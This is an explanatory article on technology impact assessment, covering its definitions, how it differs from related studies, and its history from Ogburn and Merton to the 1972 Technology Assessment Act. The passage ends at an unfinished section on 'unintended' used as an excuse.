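# Technology impact assessment: its definitions and the history of its methods

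## What technology impact assessment is

Technology impact assessment is the study of how a technology may affect the society that adopts it, with special attention to unintended, indirect or delayed effects. Governments, parliaments and some companies have used it since the 1960s, mostly under the older name technology assessment (TA), to inform decisions about funding, regulating or adopting new technologies.

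In a standard example from 1971, Joseph Coates, who led the US National Science Foundation's technology assessment programme in the 1970s, traced a chain of effects from the television set. Alan Porter's 1995 survey of the field, *Technology Assessment*, reproduces the chain. The first-order effect, the change that a technology brings about directly, was a new source of entertainment in the home. The second-order effect was that people stayed in more and went to clubs and bars less often. Neighbours who seldom met knew each other less well (third order) and found it harder to act together on common problems (fourth). Cut off from their neighbours, family members relied on one another for most of their psychological needs (fifth). Some spouses could not meet those needs, and the frustration could end in divorce (sixth).

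Everything after the first link is a higher-order effect, an effect of an effect. Coates wrote similar chains for the automobile and the refrigerator, and because those also end with a sixth-order divorce, Porter calls the whole set "semi-serious". The television chain contains no measurements, so it cannot be used to tell how much of any rise in divorce television caused. It is more useful as a list of things to investigate. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the professional body for this kind of work, takes a similar view of the field as a whole. Its *Technology Assessment* states that assessors aimed only to give early warning of trends and risks, never to predict exact effects and their timing.

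### Three definitions

In 1976 Coates defined technology assessment as a group of "policy studies" that "systematically examine the effects on society". These are effects that "may occur" when somebody introduces a new technology, or when an existing one is "extended, or modified". He said these studies emphasize consequences "that are unintended, indirect, or delayed".

The phrase "policy studies" means that the work is done to help somebody make a decision. Porter takes Coates's "systematically" to mean as orderly and comprehensive as possible, and "effects on society" to mean impacts across all sectors. The words "extended, or modified" cover old technologies that spread to new uses or change their form. "May occur" is also important because, according to Porter, an assessment can reduce uncertainty about the future but cannot describe it with certainty. The three closing adjectives describe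 impacts that economic analyses had traditionally left out.

In technology impact assessment, "technology" has a wide meaning. According to Timothy Atkeson's *Technology Assessment* (1974), a US Senate report counted supersonic aircraft, pesticides and strip mining as technologies, but also Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An appendix to the report explicitly included "soft" or social inventions. Not everyone accepted this. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment in Business and Government* (1977) summarizes hearings held in June 1976, at which one academic witness took technology to mean hardware, while an official from the Department of Commerce wanted to assess regulations as well.

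IAIA credits Coates with the first formal definition, in 1976. But Atkeson, general counsel of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), quoted nearly the same sentence in 1974 without naming an author. The US Congress had just set up OTA to carry out these studies. Coates may have written the earlier version too, since he was working at OTA by 1976.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, now carries out technology assessments. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines them as the "thorough and balanced analysis of significant primary, secondary, indirect, and delayed interactions" between a technological innovation and "society, the environment, and the economy", along with the "present and foreseen consequences and effects" of those interactions. Much of this wording comes from OTA's 1977 working definition, which had the same "thorough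 and balanced analysis" and the same series from primary to delayed. Neither version contains the word "unintended". Coates had emphasized side effects, but under GAO's wording an assessor can give equal attention to the effects that a technology's promoters want.

Roger Clarke's *Technological Impact Assessment* (2025) proposes a definition for the newer name. It defines a technological impact assessment as "an examination of economic, psycho-social, political and environmental consequences" of "one or more particular applications of a particular technology" in particular contexts. The study should guide policy makers on "likely benefits, impacts, implications and contingent risks" and so "lay the groundwork for the consideration of policy alternatives". Clarke uses "consequences" for effects of all kinds, "impacts" for direct negative effects, "implications" for indirect negative effects,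 and "risks" for negative effects that may or may not happen. Most other writers in the field use "impact" for both good and bad effects.

| | Coates (1976) | GAO (2021) | Clarke (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the study assesses | Effects on society of introducing, extending or modifying a technology | Interactions of an innovation with society, the environment and the economy, and their consequences | Consequences of particular applications of a technology in particular contexts |
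| For whom | Policy makers, by implication | Congress and other policymakers | Policy makers, though the main audience may differ from study to study |
| Policy options | No mention | Optional, and never in the form of recommendations | The study prepares the ground for weighing them |

People have disagreed from early on about whether an assessment should include policy options. GAO presents these options as a set of possible actions that could increase a technology's benefits or mitigate its challenges. A GAO team may leave them out, and only four of the agency's assessments had included them by February 2021. In OTA's 1977 summary, any complete assessment includes options and alternatives. Company representatives at the 1976 hearings wanted conclusions and recommendations as well. Selwyn Enzer, a futures researcher at the University of Southern California, testified that assessors disagreed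 most about how far a team should go in making value judgements and recommending policies.

Van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues (1998), in *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment*, found the same disagreement among the early definitions, which differed chiefly on whether assessment should be neutral fact-finding or should itself judge what serves the public good. For the second view, they quote Cetron and Connor's 1972 definition of assessment as an early warning system meant to "control, and direct" technological change. Coates, GAO and Clarke instead leave the choice to whoever commissioned or reads the study.

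### Two meanings of one name

"Technology assessment" also has an unrelated meaning, the technical evaluation of equipment. An engineer comparing two radar sets or an office manager comparing printers may use the term this way. In December 1993, Porter searched four databases to find out which meaning was more common, and read a small sample of the results from three of them.

| Database | Items with the phrase | What Porter found |
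|---|---|---|
| Engineering Index (from 1985) | 369 | Almost half technical evaluation, another third medical; very few on forecasting or impacts |
| National Technical Information Service, US government research reports (from 1964) | 11,500 | Overwhelmingly technical evaluation, largely military and nuclear; perhaps 15% on impacts |
| Expanded Academic Index (from 1988) | 286 | Over 90% about an OTA report or activity |
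| Business Index (from 1988) | 426 | The most varied use of the term |

Porter does not give the sample sizes, so the percentages are rough. They still show that engineers and social scientists used one phrase for different activities, and how far the social meaning depended on a single office. Porter also counted index terms in the business database, where "Office of Technology Assessment" came up 131 times among 164 articles from 1988–89 and 37 times among 81 articles from 1992–93. If 15% of the government reports did deal with impacts, that makes about 1,700 documents, more than all the hits in the other three databases together, which is less bleak for the field than Porter's summary suggests.

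Porter concluded that the name "Technology Impact Assessment" would have spared the field "considerable confusion". Earlier, in the late 1970s, he and two colleagues had set out to found a professional association. The founding president of its defunct predecessor, the International Society for Technology Assessment, advised them above all to keep "technology assessment" out of the title, because he thought the term had failed to attract people who worked on environmental impacts. The new body became the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA).

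Medicine has its own version, health technology assessment, which evaluates drugs, devices and procedures. Porter places it close to equipment evaluation, although it can weigh clinical and economic effects, as in studies of when to use computed tomography. The wider sense also appears in medicine. The National Cancer Institute's thesaurus entry *Technology Assessment* describes a search for "first-order, intended" effects and "higher-order, unintended" ones. Order and intent don't always match in this way, since a direct effect can be unwelcome and a promoter can aim at an indirect one.

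Writers do not use the terms "technology assessment" and "technological impact assessment" consistently. In *A Brief Overview of Technology/ical {Impact} Assessment* (January 2025), Clarke saw "no material difference in meaning" between them. A few months later, in the journal article, he kept the older term, technology assessment, for government practice, which he considers too narrow, and used the newer one for broader and more open studies. Most of the literature does not make this distinction.

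### How it differs from related studies

Several other kinds of study also examine the future effects of new technologies or projects, and the people who do technology impact assessments sometimes carry them out too. The table describes the typical case of each.

| Kind of study | Object | Time horizon | Legal trigger | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment | A technology, wherever people use it | Usually long | Usually none; often a request from a legislature | Mostly existing literature and expert opinion |
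| Technology forecasting | The future capabilities and spread of a technology | Medium to long | None | Past trends and expert opinion |
| Risk assessment | A particular hazard | The period of exposure or operation | Common in licensing | Mostly quantitative, such as failure rates and disease statistics |
| Environmental impact assessment | A project or government action, often at one site | Shorter | Often a statute | Often measurements made for the study |
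| Social impact assessment | The effects of a project or policy on communities | Often the life of the project | Sometimes, as part of an environmental review | Surveys, interviews and local statistics |

Forecasting is the oldest of these related fields. Van den Ende and colleagues trace technology assessment back to forecasting studies of the 1950s, in which think tanks such as RAND projected technological trends "as such" so that large companies and government agencies could adjust their investments. Technology assessment added the study of how those trends would affect everyone else. It still needs a forecast, because the effects of a technology depend on how it develops and how many people adopt it.

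Risk assessment is narrower and more numerical than technology impact assessment. Porter's examples are epidemiological profiles of cancer and the fault trees that nuclear engineers use to calculate the probability of an accident from the failure probabilities of single components. Such methods suit known hazards. A study of television sets as a fire or radiation hazard would not have covered the loss of neighbourliness in Coates's chain of consequences.

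Environmental impact assessment is the practice closest to technology assessment. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment, but no comparable requirement exists for technology assessment. Atkeson said that a technology assessment generally covers more economic and social effects, while a much wider range of government actions calls for an impact statement. Witnesses at the 1976 hearings mostly agreed that an impact statement was a partial technology assessment. Enzer said it left out the difficult psychological, social and emotional impacts.

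The boundary between technology assessments and impact statements is less firm than it looks in the table. Federal guidelines of 1973 required impact statements to address secondary consequences, including population and economic growth, so technology assessments are not alone in covering indirect effects. Impact statements can also cover more than one site. That year, a federal appeals court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to write one on its whole programme for developing the fast breeder, a new type of nuclear reactor. The commission had argued that separate statements on two pilot plants were enough. Don Craig's urban planning thesis, *Technology Assessment* (1973), treats impact statements, forecasts and cost-benefit analyses all as partial assessments, which fairly describes how agencies used them at the time.

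### Who bears the effects, and when to look for them

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. When an oil spill fouls a beach, the hotel owners there lose money although they neither bought nor sold the oil. Whether an effect is an externality depends on who bears it, not on how many causal steps led to it, so an externality can be immediate and everyone involved may have expected it. Conversely, a higher-order effect is not an externality if it falls only on the buyer or seller, as in Coates's chain, where the people who may end up divorced are the ones who bought the television.

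Atkeson thought the law of damages could serve the same purpose as technology assessment. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if nobody can show that it was careless. Congress had applied this rule to oil spills and the Alaska pipeline. Atkeson argued that a company will examine a new technology more carefully before installing it if it has to pay for any damage and its insurers press it to avoid damage. The argument is plausible, but Atkeson named no company that had changed a design for this reason. Liability also depends on victims being able to trace the harm to its source. According to Craig, Clarence Danhof noted that some undesired consequences become perceptible only "in long retrospect", and that finding their cause then usually requires very advanced analysis.

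Timing is also difficult for assessors. Before a technology is in use, people can still change or abandon it, but there is little evidence about its effects. By the time there is more evidence, people have invested in the technology, which makes it harder to change. The judges in the breeder reactor case faced this problem when the programme already cost over $100 million a year. They said an agency must write its impact statement late enough to have something meaningful to report and early enough to influence the decision. In 1976, Sidney Galler of the Department of Commerce complained that these statements usually came after the government had committed itself and, in most cases, allocated large sums.

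A retrospective assessment is a study made after the fact. Coates's television chain is an informal example. In other retrospective studies, researchers examine whether anyone could have foreseen the effects, a question companies have had reason to ask about their own products. IAIA recounts that Whirlpool, an American maker of household appliances, launched a trash compactor in the 1970s without fully assessing its environmental and social implications. Concern about waste disposal led to hostile press coverage and local bans. The company withdrew the compactor and later reintroduced it, without full commercial success.

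Assessment can also continue while a technology spreads. Porter recommended a standing process in which assessors monitor new technologies, commission studies where needed and revise their projections as information comes in. Some philosophers would treat every new technology as a social experiment that needs continuous monitoring. No institution has formally tested that idea, according to *Chapter 13 chapter summary*, from Oxford University Press' online companion to a textbook.

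### A short chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1920s and 1930s | American social scientists study the social effects of inventions |
| 1950s | Think tanks produce technology forecasts for companies and government agencies |
| Mid-1960s | The term "technology assessment" comes into use |
| 1969 | Congress passes the National Environmental Policy Act |
| 1972 | The Technology Assessment Act establishes OTA |
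| 1974 | OTA publishes its first major assessment |
| 1976 | Coates publishes his definition |
| 1983 | France sets up a parliamentary office for technology assessment |
| 1986 | Denmark sets up the Danish Board of Technology |
| 1990 | European offices form the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network |
| 1995 | Congress ends OTA's funding |
| 2002 | GAO begins to carry out technology assessments |
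| 2008 | GAO makes technology assessment a permanent function |
| 2019 | GAO forms a dedicated science and technology team |
| 2026 | Clarke's framework for technological impact assessment appears in a journal issue |

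## From social theory to an Act of Congress, 1922–1972

The sociologist William Ogburn gave American social science its first theory of delayed effects in *Social Change* (1922). Ogburn separated material culture, such as tools, factories and houses, from the "adaptive culture" of laws, customs and beliefs that people develop to live with it. The two depend on each other but change at different speeds. When machinery changes first and the law follows decades later, the interval is a cultural lag, and Ogburn thought people suffered during it.

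His best-known case was industrial accidents. Under the old common law, injured workers had to sue their employer and prove fault, and they could lose if a fellow worker had caused the accident or if they had knowingly taken a dangerous job. These rules suited small workshops, but after the Civil War fast machinery spread through American factories and injured many people. Few states had effective compensation laws before 1910, so for several decades injured workers and their families bore losses that an earlier law would have spread across the industry.

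In a 1957 essay, Ogburn set out a four-step test for a lag. The investigator identifies two parts of a culture, shows that they once fitted together well, uses dates to show that one changed earlier or more than the other, and shows that they now fit together less well. Historians can establish the dates, but the last step is harder because whether the fit is worse depends on whose interests count. A factory owner in 1890, for example, may have been content with the common law. By 1957 Ogburn also accepted that technology could be the part that lagged, with ideas or laws changing first.

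### The federal report of 1937

Ogburn also tried to list the effects of inventions. He and S. C. Gilfillan, a historian of invention, compiled 150 effects of radio for *Recent Social Trends*, a survey commissioned by President Hoover and published in 1933. Some entries were broad, such as the weakening of regional differences or the spread of city music into the countryside. The list gave no sizes or dates for the effects, so a reader could not tell which mattered most.

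Four years later the National Resources Committee, a planning body of the Roosevelt administration, published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a study led by Ogburn. It covered agriculture, mining, transport, communication and other industries, and singled out thirteen inventions likely to have large effects, including the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics and television. Ogburn asked whether Southern workers displaced by the cotton picker would move to northern and western cities, and whether the government would plan for them in time.

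In his chapter, Gilfillan measured the delay for nineteen inventions that came into use in the generation before 1913 and that a poll had rated the most useful. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use. Commercial success took another 14 years and important use 12 more, or about 50 years from the first serious work.

The committee found this encouraging, because if inventions take so long to spread, a government has time to anticipate them. The committee recommended that several federal departments form a joint committee to watch new technology and identify the occupations it threatened. Of technology's effects, unemployment worried people most in the Depression, and it got more attention than harm to health or nature.

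An average delay is a poor guide to any single invention, however. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs less than seven years later. The report's list of thirteen inventions omitted nuclear energy, antibiotics and the electronic computer.

### Merton's five sources

In 1936 Robert Merton, a sociologist at Harvard, published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Ogburn had studied institutions that adjust too slowly, while Merton wanted to know why people who act with a clear purpose get results they did not foresee. The insecticide DDT, which came into civilian use in 1945, illustrates three of the five reasons he found.

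One reason is ignorance. When American farmers began spraying DDT in 1945, nobody knew that it would accumulate along food chains and thin the eggshells of hawks and pelicans. Biologists established that only in the late 1960s. Merton did not think more research could always solve the problem. Some outcomes depend on too many small causes to predict, and research takes time and money that people need for other purposes, so acting on partial knowledge can be sensible.

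Another is error, which often comes from habit. People assume that what worked before will work again. A grower, for example, may keep spraying the same chemical after the insects have become resistant to it.

Merton called his third source the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the immediate result so badly that they do not consider any further effects. For example, a grower trying to save a crop this week may never ask what else a pesticide kills, although any entomologist could tell them that it also kills the insects that eat the pests.

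Basic values can have the same effect, because people who believe that an act is their duty may not consider its consequences. In Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty grew rich, and their wealth then undermined their frugality.

Finally, a public prediction can defeat itself. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate while workers grew poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organized partly in response to it, and their unions slowed the development Marx had predicted. Technology assessors face the same problem, unlike astronomers, whose announcements do not change a comet's course. An assessor who warns of a harm usually hopes that people will act on the warning and prevent the harm, but later critics then cannot tell whether the warning worked or was mistaken.

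Merton pointed out that unanticipated consequences need not be bad. (Later writers mostly replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended", which has a different meaning.) He also warned that it is hard to show that a particular action caused a particular result, and hard to establish what people originally intended, because they tend to invent reasons afterwards.

### Pesticides, cars and the supersonic transport

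By the 1960s these academic questions had become political ones. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) described the damage that DDT and similar chemicals did to wildlife. The federal government banned most uses of DDT in 1972, 27 years after its general release. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused car makers of neglecting design changes that would protect people in a crash. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, a year in which about 50,000 Americans died on the roads. People had known for decades that cars killed people, so this case fits Ogburn's account of lag better than Merton's account of ignorance.

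People argued about the side effects of the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner meant to fly faster than sound, before anyone had built one. President Kennedy proposed it in 1963. Supersonic aircraft trail a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. Engineers measured the boom's strength as a rise in air pressure, in pounds per square foot. According to Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the proposal listed "some scattered public reaction" at 1.5 pounds, probable reaction, especially at night, at 2 pounds, and a boom like thunder or an explosion at close range at 2.5 pounds. The boom reaches a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic part of the flight, so a plane crossing the continent could have disturbed millions of people.

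The planners had thus foreseen the boom, but they could not settle how much of it people would tolerate, and members of Congress had little way of checking the answers they got. Kellman (1974), in *Assessing Technology for Policy Makers*, traced congressional interest in technology assessment to these debates. Opponents of the SST tried to forecast its consequences, but its supporters generally had more experts. Congress had to judge between them without expertise of its own, and it ended the funding in 1971.

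Kellman was too hopeful in thinking that technology assessment could have determined "conclusively" the long-range costs of the SST and DDT. Much of the biology needed to assess DDT was not yet known when spraying began.

### Daddario's subcommittee

Emilio Daddario, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired a House subcommittee on science, research and development from 1963. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, shows that the subcommittee's first concern was the balance of power between Congress and the executive. Space and defence programmes had grown very large, and the president had scientists to advise him while Congress had almost none. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees often relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. His bill for a congressional science office never reached the floor.

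Daddario added a concern with side effects. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (Hahn and Chalk, 1972), a guide for members of Congress, credits his subcommittee's October 1966 report with the first use of the term "technology assessment". The report's examples of side effects were technological unemployment, toxic pesticides, pollution, exhausted resources, radioactive waste, and invasions of privacy by electronic snooping and computer data banks. The subcommittee wanted an "early warning" system for both good and bad results.

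In 1937, Ogburn's committee had taken the hopeful view that the slow spread of inventions left time to prepare. The 1966 report by Daddario's subcommittee rejected the assumption that there would be time to fix problems on "a leisurely shakedown cruise". In a 1967 statement, Daddario added that many major impacts were irreversible.

Daddario's statement also defined technology assessment at length. He wanted studies to uncover desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences, in both the short and the long term, but only those predictable "with a useful degree of probability". This limit made the work manageable, but it also excluded most of the consequences that Merton had attributed to ignorance.

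Daddario introduced a first bill in March 1967, mainly to start a discussion. The subcommittee then asked for outside studies. The Legislative Reference Service, the research arm of the Library of Congress, examined fourteen past cases in which Congress had gathered technical information. The National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering each reported in July 1969.

### The argument of the National Academy of Sciences

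Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, chaired the panel that wrote the National Academy of Sciences' *Technology* (1969). Its members included the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, historians, lawyers and engineers from industry. They began with case studies, hoping to learn from times when people had failed to anticipate the impact of new technologies. Brooks wrote that they wanted to find out how the same decisions could be made better a second time.

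The panel gave up on case studies because technologies and their effects varied so much that no reasonable number of cases could represent them all. It had already collected a good deal of material, including a history of the national highway programme by Louis Mayo of George Washington University, but used it only as background and left it out of the report. The omission weakened the report, because cases do not have to be representative to show where a warning was held up, and the Legislative Reference Service managed with fourteen. Without cases, the panel could explain why assessments were likely to fail but had less evidence on whether better ones would have succeeded.

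The panel divided the obstacles into limits on thinking and limits in institutions. The limits on thinking included failures of imagination, poor data and gaps in basic science. People tend to judge a new technology by its predecessor. Someone who saw the car as a faster carriage would have thought about horses and road surfaces, but probably not about the growth of suburbs. The panel's appendix, *Structuring the Tasks of Assessment and Response*, therefore describes "the automobile" as a system that includes dealers, service stations, highways, traffic police, accident law and insurance.

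The appendix also explains why people discover some effects late. Reactors and jet aircraft begin as a few large projects, usually with public money, which gives people a chance to ask questions. Cars, televisions, computers and farm machinery spread through many small purchases, and people notice significant effects only once use is widespread. Different technologies may also contribute to the same effect. The panel's example was the decay of city centres, to which cars and several public policies had contributed. A study that traced one technology's chain of effects could miss this kind of combined effect.

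Market externalities were the main institutional obstacle. A firm that pays nothing for the smoke it emits has no financial reason to count the damage. The panel also drew on Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell, who had described a "tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. Travellers in Ithaca, New York, chose cars, buses or planes for most trips, and the railway lost so many passengers that it closed its service. The train had been the only dependable way out of town in bad weather. People might have paid to keep it available, but they never had the chance to make that choice.

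Government agencies could have corrected for such failures, but they had narrow missions of their own. In its chapter *Approaches and Recommendations*, the panel complained that existing bodies confused promoting a technology with regulating and evaluating it. The Federal Aviation Agency, for instance, was responsible for developing the supersonic transport, which made it a poor judge of whether the country should have one.

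Two principles followed for decision makers. The first was to give more weight to preserving future options. Other things being equal, they should prefer projects that leave room to change course, and count irreversibility against a project. The second concerned who should bear the burden of uncertainty. In the past, a profitable technology could usually go ahead until its critics proved that it did harm. The panel thought this put too much of the burden on the critics, who seldom had the money or data to do the research. It also did not want to ban everything of uncertain safety, so it asked for more research before and during development to reduce the uncertainty.

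### A body that could study but not act

The panel proposed a new federal body that should be "empowered to study and to recommend but not to act". It would not be responsible for promoting any technology or controlling any hazard, and above all it would have no authority to approve or block a project. Some people wanted an environmental agency with the power to forbid harmful technologies. The panel objected that such an agency would attract political pressure it could not resist, and that elected politicians should make the choices between competing values.

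Brooks and his colleagues wanted a neutral body but recognized that it would be ignored unless it was close to power. They proposed placing one part near the president, in an enlarged Office of Science and Technology, and another in Congress, but they disagreed about which part should have central responsibility. At first the new body would study only technologies that federal policy strongly affected. "Surrogate representatives" would speak for interests too weak or scattered to organize.

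The panel spent several pages on the harm its proposed institution might do, which was unusual for people proposing one. Companies had already used warnings of danger against competing technologies in construction and transport. A study that identified early who would lose from a technology would help those people organize against it. Problems are also easier to foresee than the inventions that will solve them. Here the panel cited the economist Albert Hirschman, who had argued in 1967 that people often take on worthwhile projects only because they underestimate the difficulties, and then find solutions under pressure. If Hirschman was right, some ignorance is useful, and a very thorough assessment could prevent good projects as well as bad ones.

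The panel nevertheless doubted that better assessment would reduce total innovation, and expected it to change the kinds of innovation that occurred. One member, Morris Tanenbaum of Western Electric, did not fully agree and wrote a separate statement, but neither he nor the rest of the panel had data on the question.

### The engineers' pilot assessments

The National Academy of Engineering's committee carried out three experimental assessments for its companion report, *A Study of Technology Assessment*. They covered the noise of subsonic aircraft, teaching aids such as instructional television and computer-aided instruction, and multiphasic health screening, in which a patient has a series of medical tests in one visit. Hahn and Chalk report that the committee derived a set of techniques for future assessments from these trials.

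The trials showed that a group of experts could produce an assessment, but not that its forecasts would be right, because the committee reported at once and had no later outcomes to compare them with. The trials were also easier than assessing a technology still being designed, since all three technologies were already in use in 1969 and jet noise was a familiar complaint.

The two academies disagreed about who should carry out assessments. *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*, a survey of the legislative history, compares their positions. The scientists wanted broad public participation early in a technology's development, while the engineers wanted a task force whose members were chosen for their expertise and who would hear the views of affected groups. The engineers argued that experts with a wide enough range of interests could "neutralize the biases" of the organizations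 they came from. They based this on their own experience, and an outsider might have judged the same task forces differently.

At the hearings that autumn, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories agreed that assessments "must be made by experts". Raphael Kasper of George Washington University thought it dangerous to suppose that the public could no longer make rational decisions about technology, though he admitted that nobody had worked out how to involve the public. Brooks favoured less openness than his panel's report might suggest. He had written after a seminar in 1967 that the evidence behind a decision should be public, but that exposing every tentative hypothesis along the way would destroy the integrity of the process.

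### "Technology arrestment"

Industry leaders and other critics feared that technology assessment would lead to regulation. They called it "technology arrestment" or "technology harassment", and some said it could subvert democracy.

Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, made a more careful case against it before the subcommittee. He testified that human societies are so complex that no committee can work out a technology's direct or indirect effects on them, "even in the past". He thought Congress should abandon expert forecasts and make each polluter pay a fee. Companies would then have a reason to reduce the damage, and the government would not have to predict how they would do it.

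Daddario replied that regulation was "exactly what we do not intend to do". His committee had no plan to control "every gadget that comes down" and wanted Congress to understand the complicated programmes it was already paying for.

This answered the charge of regulation but not Ruff's main point. A better answer would have been that setting a fee also requires knowing which substance does the damage and roughly how much. No legislator could have set the right fee for DDT in 1945. Ruff's proposal was stronger for pollution that people had already identified and could measure, because it did not depend on foresight.

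The critics also had a point about influence, because a body with no formal power can still stop a project if its reports frighten investors or voters. The Academy of Sciences panel had conceded that the new assessors would create "large new worries for the innovator". The sponsors could promise only that Congress would make the final decision.

Kunkle finds that the dispute led the bill's supporters to say less about managing technology and more about information for Congress. By the House debate of February 1972, Daddario had left Congress to run for governor of Connecticut. His successor, John Davis of Georgia, assured members that the office would have no policy-making powers over them. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, said that Congress was too often "flying blind". Others objected to the cost, and H. R. Gross of Iowa called the proposal "one more boondoggling board".

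Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, raised a different objection, that the bill let the president indirectly control the office through his appointments to its board. The House voted 29 to 19 for his amendment, which allowed only members of Congress to sit on the board. The public's share of the seats had shrunk with each version since the first bill.

| Version | Public members on the governing board |
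|---|---|
| Daddario's first bill, 1967 | 5 of 5 |
| First bill of 1970 | 7 of 13 |
| Revised bill of 1970 | 6 of 14 |
| Bill of 1971 | 4 of 11 |
| As the House passed it, February 1972 | 0 of 10 |
| The Act, October 1972 | 0 of 13 |

The amended bill passed the House by 256 votes to 118. Democrats voted 180 to 39 for it, and Republicans voted 79 to 76 against it. The Senate restored some of the director's authority and added a council with ten public members, which could advise the board but not direct it. President Nixon signed the Act on 13 October 1972.

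### What the Act says

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 gave the new Office of Technology Assessment the basic function of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applications of technology.

One of the 1970 bills had promised an "early warning". The Act's word, "indication", is milder and can also refer to something good. Hahn and Chalk do not explain the change, but it suited sponsors who were trying to counter the charge of arrestment. "Early" refers to when Congress should hear about an impact, not how soon the impact appears. The Act does not specify the stage of a technology's development at which a study should begin.

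Read strictly, "probable" excludes an event that is unlikely but would be disastrous, such as a severe reactor accident. Daddario's condition of a useful degree of probability had the same weakness.

The sponsors wrote their answer to their critics into law with the phrase "beneficial and adverse". *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, welcomed the phrase, remarking that assessment could be a throttle as well as a brake. Markets may neglect a desirable technology if its inventor cannot keep enough of the profit, and an assessment could draw attention to it.

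The Act then lists eight duties. OTA had to identify existing or probable impacts and, "where possible", ascertain cause and effect. Only the duty to ascertain cause and effect was qualified in this way. Congress in effect accepted Merton's warning about causes by letting OTA report an impact without proving what had produced it. OTA also had to identify alternative technologies and alternative programmes, compare their impacts, and tell Congress where more research was necessary.

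The Act provides that "no recommendation shall be reported from the Board" without the assent of a majority, which implies that a majority could approve one, although the magazine *Resources* reported that the Act did not allow OTA to make recommendations. OTA could also look at private technology, because the Act says only that the information will be useful "particularly" where federal support, management or regulation is in question. *Resources*, however, reported that Congress had followed the Academy panel in restricting OTA to government projects. Congress did drop the half of the panel's plan that was in the executive branch.

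The Act never defines technology assessment. Kellman, writing two years later, found that most of the literature did not define it clearly either. He repeated a commentator's joke that the idea had come to sound as marvellous as motherhood, except that "no one knows how to get pregnant".

The Act also does not contain the words "unintended", "indirect" or "delayed", which Coates later used in his definition. Nor does it contain "long-range", although Daddario had spoken of long-range effects in 1967 and again in 1970. Congress asked for information on "physical, biological, economic, social, and political effects", classifying them by subject but not by how directly or how soon they followed from a technology. An office could have complied with the wording of most of these duties by studying only a technology's immediate, intended results.

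Commentary soon restored the missing words. In December 1972, two months after the signing, Hahn and Chalk described technology assessment as the analysis of "all significant primary, secondary, indirect and delayed consequences". The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) used much the same terms for its working definition in 1977. In its annual report for 1975, OTA had described its job as helping to define the probable consequences of technological solutions, "both direct and indirect".

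## Unintended, indirect and delayed: what the three words mean

Coates's 1976 definition lists unintended, indirect and delayed consequences separately, but writers of the period often ran them together. Guy Black (1971), in *Technology Assessment—What Should It Be?*, described second-order effects as "unwanted and unlooked-for by-products" of a programme, which mixes how an effect arises with whether anyone expected or wanted it. Metlay (1973), in *A study of the attitudes and behavior of technological dissent*, used "secondary or indirect effects" to mean unforeseen consequences. The German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences still mixes the categories in *Technology assessment*, where it describes unintended consequences as often unforeseeable, sometimes long delayed and usually undesirable.

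These properties often occur together, but they are independent. Whether an effect is unintended depends on what somebody was trying to do. Whether it is indirect depends on the causal steps that lead to it, and whether it is delayed depends on how long it takes to appear.

### Unintended

An unintended consequence is one that the people who introduced a technology did not aim for, whether or not they foresaw it. An unanticipated consequence is one they did not foresee. The five sources of unanticipated consequences that Merton listed in 1936 explain only failures of foresight, though he later used the two words as synonyms. The following table combines the two distinctions.

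| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Television entertains people at home | No cases, if "anticipated" means "thought possible" |
| Unintended but welcome | Barbed wire makes branding unnecessary, which raises the value of a hide by over two dollars | Barbed wire makes cattle towns such as Abilene more orderly |
| Unintended and unwelcome | A painkiller makes the patient drowsy | DDT thins the eggshells of hawks |

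The top right cell is empty because people cannot aim at a result they have never thought of. They can aim at one they do not expect, as an inventor does when building a machine that will probably fail. An assessor can still examine that result because somebody has thought of it.

Andrews (2024), in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor expects the drowsiness without wanting it, and advises the patient not to drive. The sonic boom of the supersonic transport was also unintended but anticipated, since its planners had estimated how people would react. Andrews reports that futurists try to turn unanticipated consequences into anticipated ones. The effect is still unintended, but somebody then has to decide whether to accept it.

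The barbed wire cases come from Metlay. Farmers on the American prairie had too little wood or stone for fences, and within about five years of the wire's invention they and the ranchers had put up half a million miles of it. The wire kept cattle off the crops and reduced theft. It also brought shopkeepers, creameries and packing houses to the region, and helped put the cowboys of the long cattle drives out of work. Metlay classes these effects as anticipated or secondary, but gives little evidence of what people expected in the 1870s, so the two barbed wire entries in the table are uncertain.

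The same history shows that one person may intend an effect that another does not. Small stockmen accused the large ranchers of using fences to block the way to water holes. Blocking access was at most a side effect for the wire's manufacturers, but it may have been the purpose for a rancher who wanted the water. An assessor who calls an effect unintended therefore has to say who did not intend it.

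### "Unintended" as an excuse

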